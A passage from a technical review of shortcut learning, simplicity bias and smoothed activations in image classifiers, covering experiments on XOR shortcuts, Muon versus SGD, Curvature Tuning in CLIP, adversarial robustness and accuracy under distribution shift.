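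For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. Exceptions pull the shortcut weights back, and the shortcut stops growing when the two pulls balance, at a score of $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$. Both groups of examples still exert some pull at that point, and both favour XOR. In the simplified model the XOR weight then grows at the rate

$$R = 2q(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

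per unit of training time. The rate is 0.40 if one example in ten is an exception, 0.09 for one in a hundred, and 0.014 for one in a thousand. The calculation considers one unit by itself, so the numbers are a rough guide, but they do suggest that rare exceptions delay the correct rule much more than they prevent it.

In simulations with 100 coordinates and ten units, XOR stayed suppressed at $q=0.1$. At larger values of $q$, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, and accuracy on the exceptions eventually became perfect. The network also kept the shortcut, with little overlap between the units that carried it and those that computed XOR. Some methods for repairing biased networks retrain only the last layer, assuming that the useful feature is already present. These simulations give some reason to think that this assumption can hold.

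### Training models to differ

If every ordinary run finds the same feature, one remedy is to penalize agreement. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a collection of classifiers $g_1, g_2, \dots$ on the same data and minimize

$$\sum_i \text{loss}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i\ne j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th training example, either as raw input or as features from a shared network, and $\nabla g_i$ is the slope of the classifier's top score. The second term is large when two classifiers respond to the same changes in the input. In the four-point example, the score behind the vertical line changes only with horizontal movement and the score behind the three cuts only with vertical movement. Their slopes are perpendicular and the penalty is zero, whereas two copies of the vertical line would pay it in full.

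The penalty leads to more complex models even though it does not measure complexity. The default solution is already at the simple end of the range, so a model that has to differ from it can only be more complex. The penalty also matters for distribution shift because the classifiers all agree at the training examples, but their different slopes make their predictions diverge as the input moves away from those examples.

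Teney and colleagues extended the digit-and-photograph test to images with four blocks, one each from MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, each of which predicts the label. They trained 32 ordinary models with each of several popular kinds of regularization, and repeated this five times. Every model used only the MNIST digit and scored at chance on the other three blocks. The collections trained with the slope penalty learned patterns from the image that ordinary training had missed. The method also improved results on a dataset of human activities with misleading backgrounds and on object recognition across photographs, paintings and other styles.

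Someone still has to choose a model from the collection, and the training data can't help with that. Teney and colleagues accept this and leave the choice to a separate selection step, which can use a small set of shifted examples or an expert's inspection. This is an advantage over methods that need extra information about every training example, but some extra information is still necessary.

Another approach is to block the features that earlier models used. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer network on the joined digits and photographs, recorded the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix, and retrained the network from scratch with those directions blocked. He repeated this many times, blocking more directions each time.

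Yunis tested each network by replacing either the digit or the photograph in every picture with one from the other class, while keeping the label. In the first rounds, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error and swapping the photographs had no effect. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced more than 70% error, so those networks used the photographs. But their error on ordinary validation pictures also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify and the method had damaged the digit signal.

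Yunis also tested whether networks that never use the photographs still carry information about them. He trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle-layer activity of five early-round networks. It was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for five late-round networks was 69.3%, with a spread of 3.9 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference between the two groups.

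This is weak evidence that ordinary training preserves the CIFAR signal. Yunis warns that the percentages are probably too high because the linear classifier was nearly as large as the original network. Random weights also pass on some information about their input, so a score above chance doesn't show that the network learned anything about cars. The result does show that the middle layers kept some information about the photographs.

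The blocking method barely helped on larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and tested how well their features supported a linear classifier for CIFAR-100. The combined features of ten networks trained from independent random starts gave 29.8% accuracy, and those of ten networks trained with the blocking method gave 30.4%. Penalizing similarity between the networks' internal representations of the same images worked better, at 35.7%. A single network four times as wide reached only 25.1%, so in this test a bigger model was no substitute for a varied collection. The same penalty did not improve language models' performance on unfamiliar text.

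### When the preference keeps a shortcut out

A shortcut can be complex. For example, hospital scanners might leave faint marks that reveal where a scan came from, and hence how likely the patient is to be ill. If a network has to memorize hundreds of these marks to benefit, a preference for simple functions makes it less likely to learn the shortcut.

Simplicity alone does not guarantee this or any other kind of generalization. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that classical learning theory defines simplicity for a whole class of models and proves that it leads to good generalization, while newer explanations of neural networks rely on the simplicity of an individual model, for which no such proof exists. Marty and colleagues' compression account is more useful in practice because it predicts when a network will switch from one feature to another.

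As before, the total cost is the length of the model, $L(p)$, plus the cost of the labels, both in bits. Part of the label cost is unavoidable noise, which is the same for every model. Leaving it out, the preferred model $p$ for $N$ examples is the one that minimizes

$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

where $D(p)$ is the average number of excess bits per example, compared with the best possible prediction. The first term is paid once and the second for every example. A simple model therefore wins on small datasets and an accurate one on large datasets.

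Consider three rules with made-up costs. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example. A robust rule, which keeps working after a shift, takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.10. An environment-dependent rule first works out where the example came from, then uses whatever correlation holds there. It takes 5,000 bits and wastes only 0.02. These numbers are purely illustrative, and give the following totals:

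| Examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,100 | 5,020 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **2,000** | 5,200 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | **7,000** |

The learner switches from the shortcut to the robust rule at $N = 900/0.20 = 4{,}500$, where savings of 0.20 bits per example offset the robust rule's 900 extra bits. It switches from the robust rule to the environment-dependent rule at $N = 4{,}000/0.08 = 50{,}000$, where savings of 0.08 bits per example offset another 4,000 bits. Increasing the training set past 4,500 examples therefore makes the learner more robust, but increasing it past 50,000 makes it less robust, because the environment-dependent rule fails in an environment that the training set did not contain.

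There may be no dataset size at which the robust rule is preferred. If the shortcut wasted only 0.11 bits per example, the robust rule would need 90,000 examples to overtake it, and by then the environment-dependent rule would use fewer total bits than either. In this example, the shortcut must waste at least 0.118 bits per example for the robust rule ever to be preferred. A perfect shortcut, like the one in the joined digits and photographs, wastes no bits, so no amount of data would displace it.

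Marty and colleagues tested the account on a version of Colored MNIST in which a network decides whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In one environment, digits below 5 are green and the rest are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. To test a simple shortcut, they took three quarters of the images from one environment. Colour alone therefore predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per example, while the digit's shape was always right.

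To create a complicated shortcut, they used equal numbers of images from the two environments, which made colour useless by itself. They also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They then added a watermark to the edge of each image, a column of black and white pixels drawn from 50 random patterns for one environment and another 50 for the other. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and combine it with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

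The account also needs a figure for $L$, the cost of describing each rule. Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly a network learns the rule. They scrambled every feature but one, trained networks on progressively larger samples, and added up how much worse the early networks predicted new examples than the final one:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

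Here $p_i$ is the model trained on the examples before the $i$-th. A rule that a network learns from a few examples has a small sum, so it counts as simple.

Finally, they trained small fully connected networks on all the features together, at many dataset sizes, and used scrambling to see which feature each network relied on. As the data grew, networks switched from colour, the simple shortcut, to shape. When the shortcut was the more complicated watermark, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and networks then switched to the watermark. Across settings with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As predicted, networks switched away from colour with less data when it was noisier, and needed more data to switch away from shape when there were more watermark patterns.

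This agreement is impressive, but the estimate of simplicity comes from training the same kind of network on each feature separately. The experiment therefore shows that learning curves for single features predict which one a network will use when several are available, but not that an independent measure of simplicity, such as a count of linear pieces, would predict this equally well. The switches were also less abrupt than the theory predicts, since real networks mixed two features near the switching point. Finally, calculating the costs requires knowing the candidate features in advance, which is rarely possible with natural data.

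The noisy-feature result of Shah and colleagues can fit this account, even though their networks kept the unreliable feature when perfect ones were available. Relying on the noisy feature takes about 0.10 extra bits per example, because it is no better than a coin flip on one example in ten. Before a network learns the slabs, each example takes up to one bit, so learning them could easily take more bits than the noisy feature adds over the whole training set. The account predicts that networks would switch to the slabs if they had many more examples. Shah and colleagues searched extensively over training settings and found no switch, but they did not vary the amount of data in that search.

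The account also fits the XOR calculations. A shortcut that fails on one example in ten uses 0.47 extra bits per example, one that fails on one in a hundred uses 0.08, and one that fails on one in a thousand uses 0.01. LaBonte and Muthukumar's growth rates fall in similar proportions. Collecting examples on which the shortcut fails should therefore help more than collecting the same number at random. Marty and colleagues likewise expect models to switch to the robust rule earlier when training environments are more varied.

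Pretraining could shift the window in either direction. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already contains part of the description, so it can learn complex rules from less data. In the illustrative example, shortening the robust rule's description from 1,000 to 500 bits would lead the learner to select it from 2,000 examples onwards. Shortening the environment-dependent rule's description from 5,000 to 2,000 bits instead would end the window at 12,500 examples. Making a pretrained model smoother is a different kind of change because much of this selection has already happened.

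### Faint and bright pixels

The strength of the preference also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that often trains networks faster. Each update of a weight matrix is a sum of independent components, some large and some small. SGD applies them as they are, while Muon rescales them to roughly equal size.

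In simple linear networks, SGD learns one component at a time, taking time proportional to $1/s$ for a component of strength $s$. A simplified version of Muon learns all components at the same speed and finishes each after a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, SGD takes four times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long. Muon therefore lacks SGD's tendency to learn a simple function first and add to it later.

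To test how this affects shortcut learning, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that indicated the digit. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimizer, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit. On the images with a misleading pixel at the standard brightness, the network trained with SGD mostly predicted the digit shown, while the one trained with Muon mostly predicted the digit indicated by the pixel.

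The result depended on how strong the shortcut was. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on the ordinary digits. As the team made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on the dominant feature, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. Muon learns both features at once, which hurts in the first case and helps in the second.

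The comparison takes each network at the point in training where it did best on the shifted test, which someone with only the training data could not identify. Still, the experiment exposes a limit of counting linear pieces, which reflects the shape of the boundary a feature needs but not the size of the feature's signal. A linear boundary can separate the classes by the pixel's position whether the pixel is faint or bright, so the count is the same in both cases, but the brightness changed which feature SGD favoured.

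Learning features at equal speed does not guarantee that a network will use all of them. Yunis trained networks with Muon on the joined digits and photographs, and the networks still did not use the photographs. Perhaps they had already reduced the loss so much by using the digits that there was little left to learn from.

Two other experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues show a benefit of learning simple functions first. In one, a linear network had to learn the same mapping of four numbers for every pairing of seven kinds of input with seven kinds of output, but it was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings. When trained with SGD, it also got the other 35 right. Simplified Muon reached an equally low training error, but the network learned the 14 pairings without finding the mapping they shared.

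In the other, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When the team tested it on steps of −2, the version trained with SGD did nearly as well as it had on steps of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. All of these experiments took minutes on a single graphics processor. Developers have used Muon to train large models, including the language model DeepSeek-V4, but Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether the same differences appear at that scale.

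## What happens when a trained model is made smoother

Networks trained with SGD and Muon differ in everything they have learned, so comparing them is a poor way to isolate the effect of smoothness. A more direct test is to take a trained network and change one setting to make its function smoother, either leaving the weights alone or retraining them briefly. When researchers did this with CLIP, which matches images with text, the smoother versions were more accurate on new photographs but less accurate under adversarial attack.

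### Rounding off the ReLU

Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, round off the ReLU's sharp corner at zero with a single parameter $\beta$. They replace every ReLU in a network with

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\, x\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta x}{1-\beta}\right) + \tfrac12(1-\beta)\ln\!\left(1+e^{x/(1-\beta)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As $\beta$ approaches 1 the function becomes the ReLU, and lower values make the corner rounder. The first smooth function in the average always lies below the ReLU and the second always lies above it. Using either one alone would shift the average output of every unit, and the shifts would build up over many layers. With $\beta = 0.7$ and an input of 1, the two functions give 0.91 and 1.01, so $f$ is 0.96, close to the ReLU's 1.

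The second derivative of $f$ is largest at zero, where it equals

$$f''(0) = \frac{2\beta+1}{8(1-\beta)}$$

The smoothed activation's second derivative peaks at 3.5 when $\beta = 0.9$, 1.6 at 0.8 and 1.0 at 0.7. A ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, so smoothing raises the curvature at almost every point, as a theorem in the later version of *Curvature Tuning* states. The slope still climbs from 0 to 1, but over a wider range of inputs, so the network bends more gently without becoming flat.

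The first version also wrongly claims that the network becomes linear at $\beta = 0$. By the formula above, $f$ is then $\tfrac{x}{4} + \tfrac12\ln(1+e^x)$, whose slope rises from ¼ to ¾. This mistake hardly affects the experiments with a single fixed $\beta$, where $\beta$ is never below 0.5.

Chang and colleagues use this activation in CLIP's two ResNet image encoders, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Their third encoder, ViT-B/16, is a transformer without ReLUs, so they adjust its LayerNorm steps instead. LayerNorm standardizes the activity in a layer, multiplies it by learned weights $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $b$. They insert one extra factor, $\gamma_s$:

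$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{s}\cdot\gamma\,\gamma_s + b$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activity. A larger $\gamma_s$ increases the scale of the values passed to the next operation, so a small change in the input moves a non-linear unit further along its curve. If the shift is zero, setting $\gamma_s = 1.5$ multiplies the unit's slope by up to 1.5 and its peak curvature by 2.25. LayerNorm scaling changes slope and curvature together, so its effects may differ from those of rounding off a ReLU.

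### A measure based on image detail

To check that these changes made CLIP simpler, Chang and colleagues first adapted a measure from *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The measure gradually blends one image into another and adds up how much a class score changes along the way. For the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the result stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at every $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.6, so it did not distinguish the smoothed networks from the original.

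Their own measure does the blending separately for coarse and fine detail:

1. Split each image into low frequencies (the bottom 25% of the range), middle frequencies and high frequencies (the top 20%).
2. Take two images from different classes and blend only one band of the first into the same band of the second, leaving the other bands unchanged.
3. Add up the changes in the class score $z$ over the steps of the blend, and divide by the distance between the two images in that band.
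4. Average over many pairs of images.

For band $k$ this gives a sensitivity

$$S^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_q \frac{|z^k_{q+1}-z^k_q|}{\lVert x_1^k-x_2^k\rVert}\right]$$

and the final measure is the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity, $S^l/S^h$. A higher ratio counts as a stronger simplicity bias.

In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, lowering $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.7 barely changed the low-frequency sensitivity (3.28 to 3.26) but reduced the high-frequency sensitivity from 2.06 to 1.36. The ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity therefore rose from 1.59 to 2.39. In the transformer, this ratio rose from 2.64 to 3.31 as $\gamma_s$ fell from 1.5 to 0.9. ResNet-101 followed the trend less regularly, with a dip at $\beta = 0.8$ that the team suspects is a numerical error.

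The ratio stays the same when every score is multiplied by ten, so it avoids the main flaw of ordinary sensitivity measures. But it measures which image detail a network responds to, and a network can respond to fine detail and still have a flat boundary. For example, a linear classifier might add up pixel values with alternating signs in a chessboard pattern. It responds only to the finest detail, so its ratio is close to zero. A rising ratio therefore shows that CLIP relies more on coarse features, but not that its decision boundary has become geometrically simpler.

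### New photographs, attacks and damaged images

Chang and colleagues set $\beta$ first and then fine-tuned the whole encoder on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. The weights could therefore adapt to the new activation, although every version had the same starting weights and training recipe. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two newer collections of photographs in the same ten classes, on adversarially altered images, and on nine kinds of corruption. The results for ResNet-50 were:

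| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corruptions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ReLU) | 96.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 26.6% |

When $\beta$ was lowered from 1.0 to 0.7, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rose by 2.1 points while accuracy under the PGD attack fell by 14.6 points. Whether smoothing makes this network more robust therefore depends on which of the two tests is used.

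The gain on new photographs is modest. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images, so 2.1 points is 42 images, and Chang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. Errors fell by about a fifth on CIFAR-10.1 and by about a sixth on the original test set, so most of the improvement under this shift could come from the network being better at CIFAR-10. ResNet-101 gained 0.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 at the same setting, and the transformer gained 0.8 points when $\gamma_s$ fell from 1.0 to 0.9.

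On corrupted images, the intermediate setting $\beta = 0.8$ was best for both ResNets, while the transformer did best without rescaling. About half of ResNet-50's average gain at 0.8 comes from impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Its accuracy on those images rose from 55.9% to 63.3% at $\beta = 0.8$, then fell to 55.4% at $\beta = 0.7$. Such a narrow peak may be due to chance, but 0.8 is still the best setting without impulse noise.

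More surprisingly, smoothing lowered accuracy on images with shot noise, the speckle in photographs taken in dim light. When $\beta$ was lowered from 1.0 to 0.7, ResNet-50's accuracy on these images fell from 38.6% to 26.2%, and ResNet-101's fell from 55.5% to 47.4%. The transformer lost nine points when $\gamma_s$ was lowered to 0.9. Speckle contains a lot of fine detail, and the frequency measure suggests that smoothed networks are less sensitive to fine detail, so accuracy should have risen. But the measure blends the fine detail of real photographs, which may be a poor guide to how a network responds to random noise.

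The team also fine-tuned CLIP on iWildCam, a collection of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested it on cameras it had seen in training and on cameras in new places. The score, macro-F1, balances missed animals against false identifications and averages over species, with 100 as the maximum. Averaged over the two tests, $\beta = 0.9$ was best for both ResNets:

| | Familiar cameras, $\beta$ = 1.0 | Familiar cameras, $\beta$ = 0.9 | New cameras, $\beta$ = 1.0 | New cameras, $\beta$ = 0.9 |
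|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.5 | 46.2 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 27.5 | 30.9 |

ResNet-50's whole gain at this setting comes from in-distribution images, and its score on new cameras fell slightly. ResNet-101 improved on both. For the transformer, Chang and colleagues conclude from the averages that a *less* simple model, with $\gamma_s = 1.1$, works better on iWildCam. On new cameras alone, however, the transformer scored about 26.6 with $\gamma_s$ at 0.9, 1.1 or 1.2, and 24.7 unaltered. Since making the model simpler helped about as much as making it more complex, the unaltered model's low score was probably due to chance.

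### Is the drop under attack real?

A robust accuracy of 41% is suspiciously high for a network without adversarial training. The limit of 0.03 per pixel is nearly 8/255, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed only half that limit to defeat an ordinary CIFAR-10 network almost completely. CLIP's pretraining may help a little, but a weak attack is a more likely explanation.

The results of the other attacks support this suspicion. The basic iterative method (BIM) differs from PGD mainly in that PGD normally starts from a random point. Yet the ReLU version of ResNet-50 kept 88.3% accuracy under BIM and 41.2% under PGD. A single large step did more damage than BIM, leaving 53.9%. Perhaps BIM's steps were too small or too few to use the whole allowance. An attack that adds momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, did the most damage of the four, leaving 27.5%.

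Robust accuracy within a given limit can't be higher than accuracy under the strongest attack tested. For ResNet-50, it is therefore at most 27.5% with ReLUs and 17.7% at $\beta = 0.7$, and a stronger attack might bring both bounds close to zero. The smoother network would then be easier for these particular attacks to fool, but hardly less robust.

The ReLU network could also look more robust than it is because its slopes change abruptly, which makes them less useful to attackers. Some defences spoil gradients in a similar but more severe way. Smoothing the network would then give attackers better slopes. In adversarial training, this also helps the defender, who uses the slopes to find training examples. Chang and colleagues didn't train on adversarial images, so only the attacker could benefit in their experiments.

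Their transfer experiments offer a partial test. They computed adversarial images on one network and tried them on another that kept its ReLUs, so any extra damage had to come from better attack images. ResNet-101 had 55.3% accuracy on PGD images computed on the ReLU version of ResNet-50 and 53.5% on those computed at $\beta = 0.7$. When the images were computed on ResNet-101 and tested on ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 52.8%. Smoother networks produced slightly better attack images, but the effect is much smaller than the 14.6-point drop it would have to explain.

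Another attack, Pixle, rearranges pixels without using slopes. It reduced the ReLU version of ResNet-50 to 15.6% and the $\beta = 0.7$ version to 3.6%. Better slopes can't explain the difference, so this is the study's best evidence that heavy smoothing made ResNet-50 more fragile. However, Pixle's changes are very different from small shifts in every pixel, and the effect isn't consistent across networks. ResNet-101 fell from 17.9% to 12.2%, with a slight rise at $\beta = 0.8$, and the transformer stayed between 90% and 93% throughout.

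Running AutoAttack at each $\beta$ would largely settle whether the drop is real. Testing the adversarial images found at $\beta = 0.7$ on the ReLU version of the same network would take less compute. If the ReLU version misclassified them nearly as often, the original attack had missed them, and most of the apparent drop would disappear.

Adversarially trained networks give clearer evidence about smoothness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with activations of three different shapes, each adjustable from very smooth to nearly a sharp corner. Robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255, was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on both sides of that range. The pattern held for two architectures, three adversarial training methods, and both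 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although they trained each setting only once.

For the activation in *Curvature Tuning*, a second derivative of 4 to 10 corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.91 and 0.96. The conversion is rough because the shapes differ, but below a second derivative of 15 the three shapes gave nearly the same results. At $\beta = 0.7$, where the second derivative is 1.0, a network would be well into the over-smooth range. Yu and colleagues think that a network with such activations cannot represent a sufficiently non-linear function. This explanation may not apply to Chang and colleagues' networks, which were not trained on adversarial images and became slightly *more* accurate on ordinary ones. Still, it makes a real loss of robustness at $\beta = 0.7$ more plausible.

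Two other comparisons of smooth activations gave different results. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activations in adversarially trained ResNet-18s and found that ReLU performed best. However, it used a single-step attack, which could overstate ReLU's robustness because abrupt changes in ReLU's slope can make the attack less effective. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) replaced ReLUs in models that rate image quality and found that smoother units gave little protection alone but sometimes strengthened training-based defences. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' slope penalty also worked much better with smooth units than with ReLUs. Smooth activations seem to help most when the model is also trained for robustness.

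### Smoothing with frozen weights

CLIP can classify images without any fine-tuning, by comparing them with a text description of each class. This makes the intervention cleaner, because $\beta$ can be changed without changing any weights. Chang and colleagues tested both ResNets on eight datasets and reported the best $\beta$ for each. Smoothing helped in 12 of the 16 cases, but only three gains exceeded one percentage point. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.5% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-101's rose from 56.1% to 61.5% on microscope images of tissue. The plain ReLU was among the candidates, so choosing the best $\beta$ could not lower accuracy.

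The original Curvature Tuning experiments have the same problem in their robustness tests. Hu, Gamba and Balestriero (2025), in the published version of *Curvature Tuning*, describe the method as adjusting a model's decision boundary with a single added parameter. The team took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, tried 31 values of $\beta$ between 0.7 and 1, and reported the best one for each benchmark. Each test used 1,000 images. The headline result for ResNet-50 was a relative gain of 1,032.64% against attacks that limit the change to each pixel:

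| Dataset | ReLU | Best $\beta$ | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 12.1% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.4% | 7.9% | 78% |
| ImageNet | 0.3% | 9.3% | 3,000% |

The headline figure averages the last column, and ImageNet dominates that average because its starting value is close to zero. In absolute terms, average robust accuracy rose by just under five points, and attacks still succeeded on about nine images in ten. The ImageNet gain is too large to have come from chance in choosing among 31 settings. Against attacks that limit the total length of the change, the average gain was 1.1 points for ResNet-50 and less for the other two networks. On corrupted images, the gain was about 0.1 points or less for all three.

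The two teams mostly tested different amounts of smoothing, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the drop that Chang and colleagues found. In the results above, the best values of $\beta$ for ResNet-50 under the pixel-limited attacks were between 0.90 and 0.93. When Chang and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.9, ResNet-50 lost half a point under PGD and ResNet-101 gained 1.6 points. They saw large losses only at 0.8. Mild smoothing may help a little or do nothing, while heavy smoothing hurts. Fine-tuning after the change could also matter, because it lets a network rebuild sharp responses through its weights.

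The evidence on transfer to new classes is sounder, because the team chose $\beta$ on separate validation images. They froze each pretrained network, trained a new linear classifier on top for each of 12 datasets, and compared ReLUs with smoothed units. Smoothing raised average accuracy from 74.0% to 75.3% for ResNet-18 and from 76.2% to 76.9% for ResNet-50, but left it at 76.5% for ResNet-152, the largest network.

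They then let training choose a separate $\beta$ for each unit, along with the weighting of the two functions in the average. On most datasets the learned values of $\beta$ clustered near 0 and near 1. The mean $\beta$ was around 0.7, but hardly any unit had that value. The best network was therefore a mixture of very smooth and very sharp units, which no single setting of $\beta$ can produce.

### Tasks that need sharper functions

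Teney and colleagues go further and learn the activation's shape from data. They define the activation by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points, joined by straight lines, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy. An inner loop trains a freshly initialized network with the activation held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the activation to reduce validation error, and the process repeats with new random weights. This produces an activation that works for the dataset in general, not just for one network.

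On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned activations barely improved on the ReLU. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended at a slightly rounded version much like GELU, a smooth activation already common in transformers. This fits the small gains from mild smoothing in CLIP, although the networks here were fully connected and had only three layers.

With the same images and labels, the result was different when the network had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten classes. Learned activations were clearly better than ReLUs and more irregular, and networks with higher measured complexity were more accurate. How much simplicity suits a task therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the data.

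Tabular data, with columns such as dates, prices and categories, can also require abrupt changes in a model's output, because a small difference in one column may completely change the answer. Across 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees. Learned activations closed the gap, and the networks did best when each input column had its own activation. On a dataset for predicting electricity prices, the boundaries were sharp and parallel to the axes, much like those of a decision tree. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and on some the simple ReLU networks were already close to the best.

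Arithmetic on a cycle, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27, needs a repeating function. ReLU networks often memorize the training sums long before they get new ones right. With a learned activation shaped like a sine wave, the network learned to generalize about ten times faster. Across 22 arithmetic tasks, networks with one shared activation averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks. With further training, some networks with learned activations got worse on new sums, but the successful ReLU networks did not.

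In all these tasks, the test examples came from the same source as the training data, so the gains in accuracy don't show that the networks are more robust to a shift. Complexity explains only part of these gains, because on SVHN, networks with learned activations and networks with ReLUs had different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

Teney and colleagues tested a shift using images that each joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph. Ordinary networks ignore the photograph in such images. The team learned one activation function to favour the digits and another to favour the photographs, and each made the network rely more on the intended half of the image. With enough further training, though, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. To learn the activation function that favoured photographs, the team also needed validation images in which only the photograph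 predicted the label, so they had to know in advance that the digit was the shortcut.

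## Whether measurements on familiar data forecast accuracy on shifted data

Developers choosing between models rarely have validation images from the shifted data, so they have to rely on measurements of familiar data. Ordinary test accuracy is the easiest of these to compute, and a geometric measure is useful for forecasting only if it adds predictive information that test accuracy doesn't provide.

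### Accuracy as a baseline

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to vision transformers, and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. For many pairs of datasets, the two accuracies of almost every model fell close to a single line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{out}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{in}}) + b$$

Here $a_{\text{in}}$ and $a_{\text{out}}$ are the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies, and $m$ and $b$ are constants for each pair of datasets. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ (the probit) converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, which stretches the scale near 100%. Going from 50% to 84% is one unit on this scale, and so is going from 84% to 97.7%.

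| Familiar data | Shifted data | $R^2$ of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | New wildlife cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | New wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

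$R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the line explains. On CIFAR-10.1, the line leaves half a percent of the variation to be explained by all other properties of the models combined, including the shape of their decision boundaries. $R^2$ is this high partly because the models differ greatly in accuracy, so geometry could still matter in a comparison between two good networks.

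Even so, accuracy on ordinary test images is a hard baseline to beat. Miller and colleagues varied the regularization, size, training time and amount of training data of CIFAR-10 models, and the models stayed on the same line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy as their accuracy changed. A regularizer that simplifies the boundary would probably improve accuracy on such a shift by about as much as its gain on ordinary test images predicts. The gains on CIFAR-10.1 from smoothing CLIP roughly fit this pattern.

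Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The relation was much looser on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise. It also failed on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue samples from several hospitals, where the shifted data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

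### When the more accurate model does worse

Camelyon17 is a stronger counterexample because accuracy on familiar and shifted data can be inversely rather than just loosely related there. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the retrained versions that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one.

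Accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied little, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers with the penalty from *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, which pushes classifiers to respond to different changes in the input. The accuracy of these classifiers on the familiar hospitals varied much more. As it increased, accuracy on the new hospital first rose and then fell.

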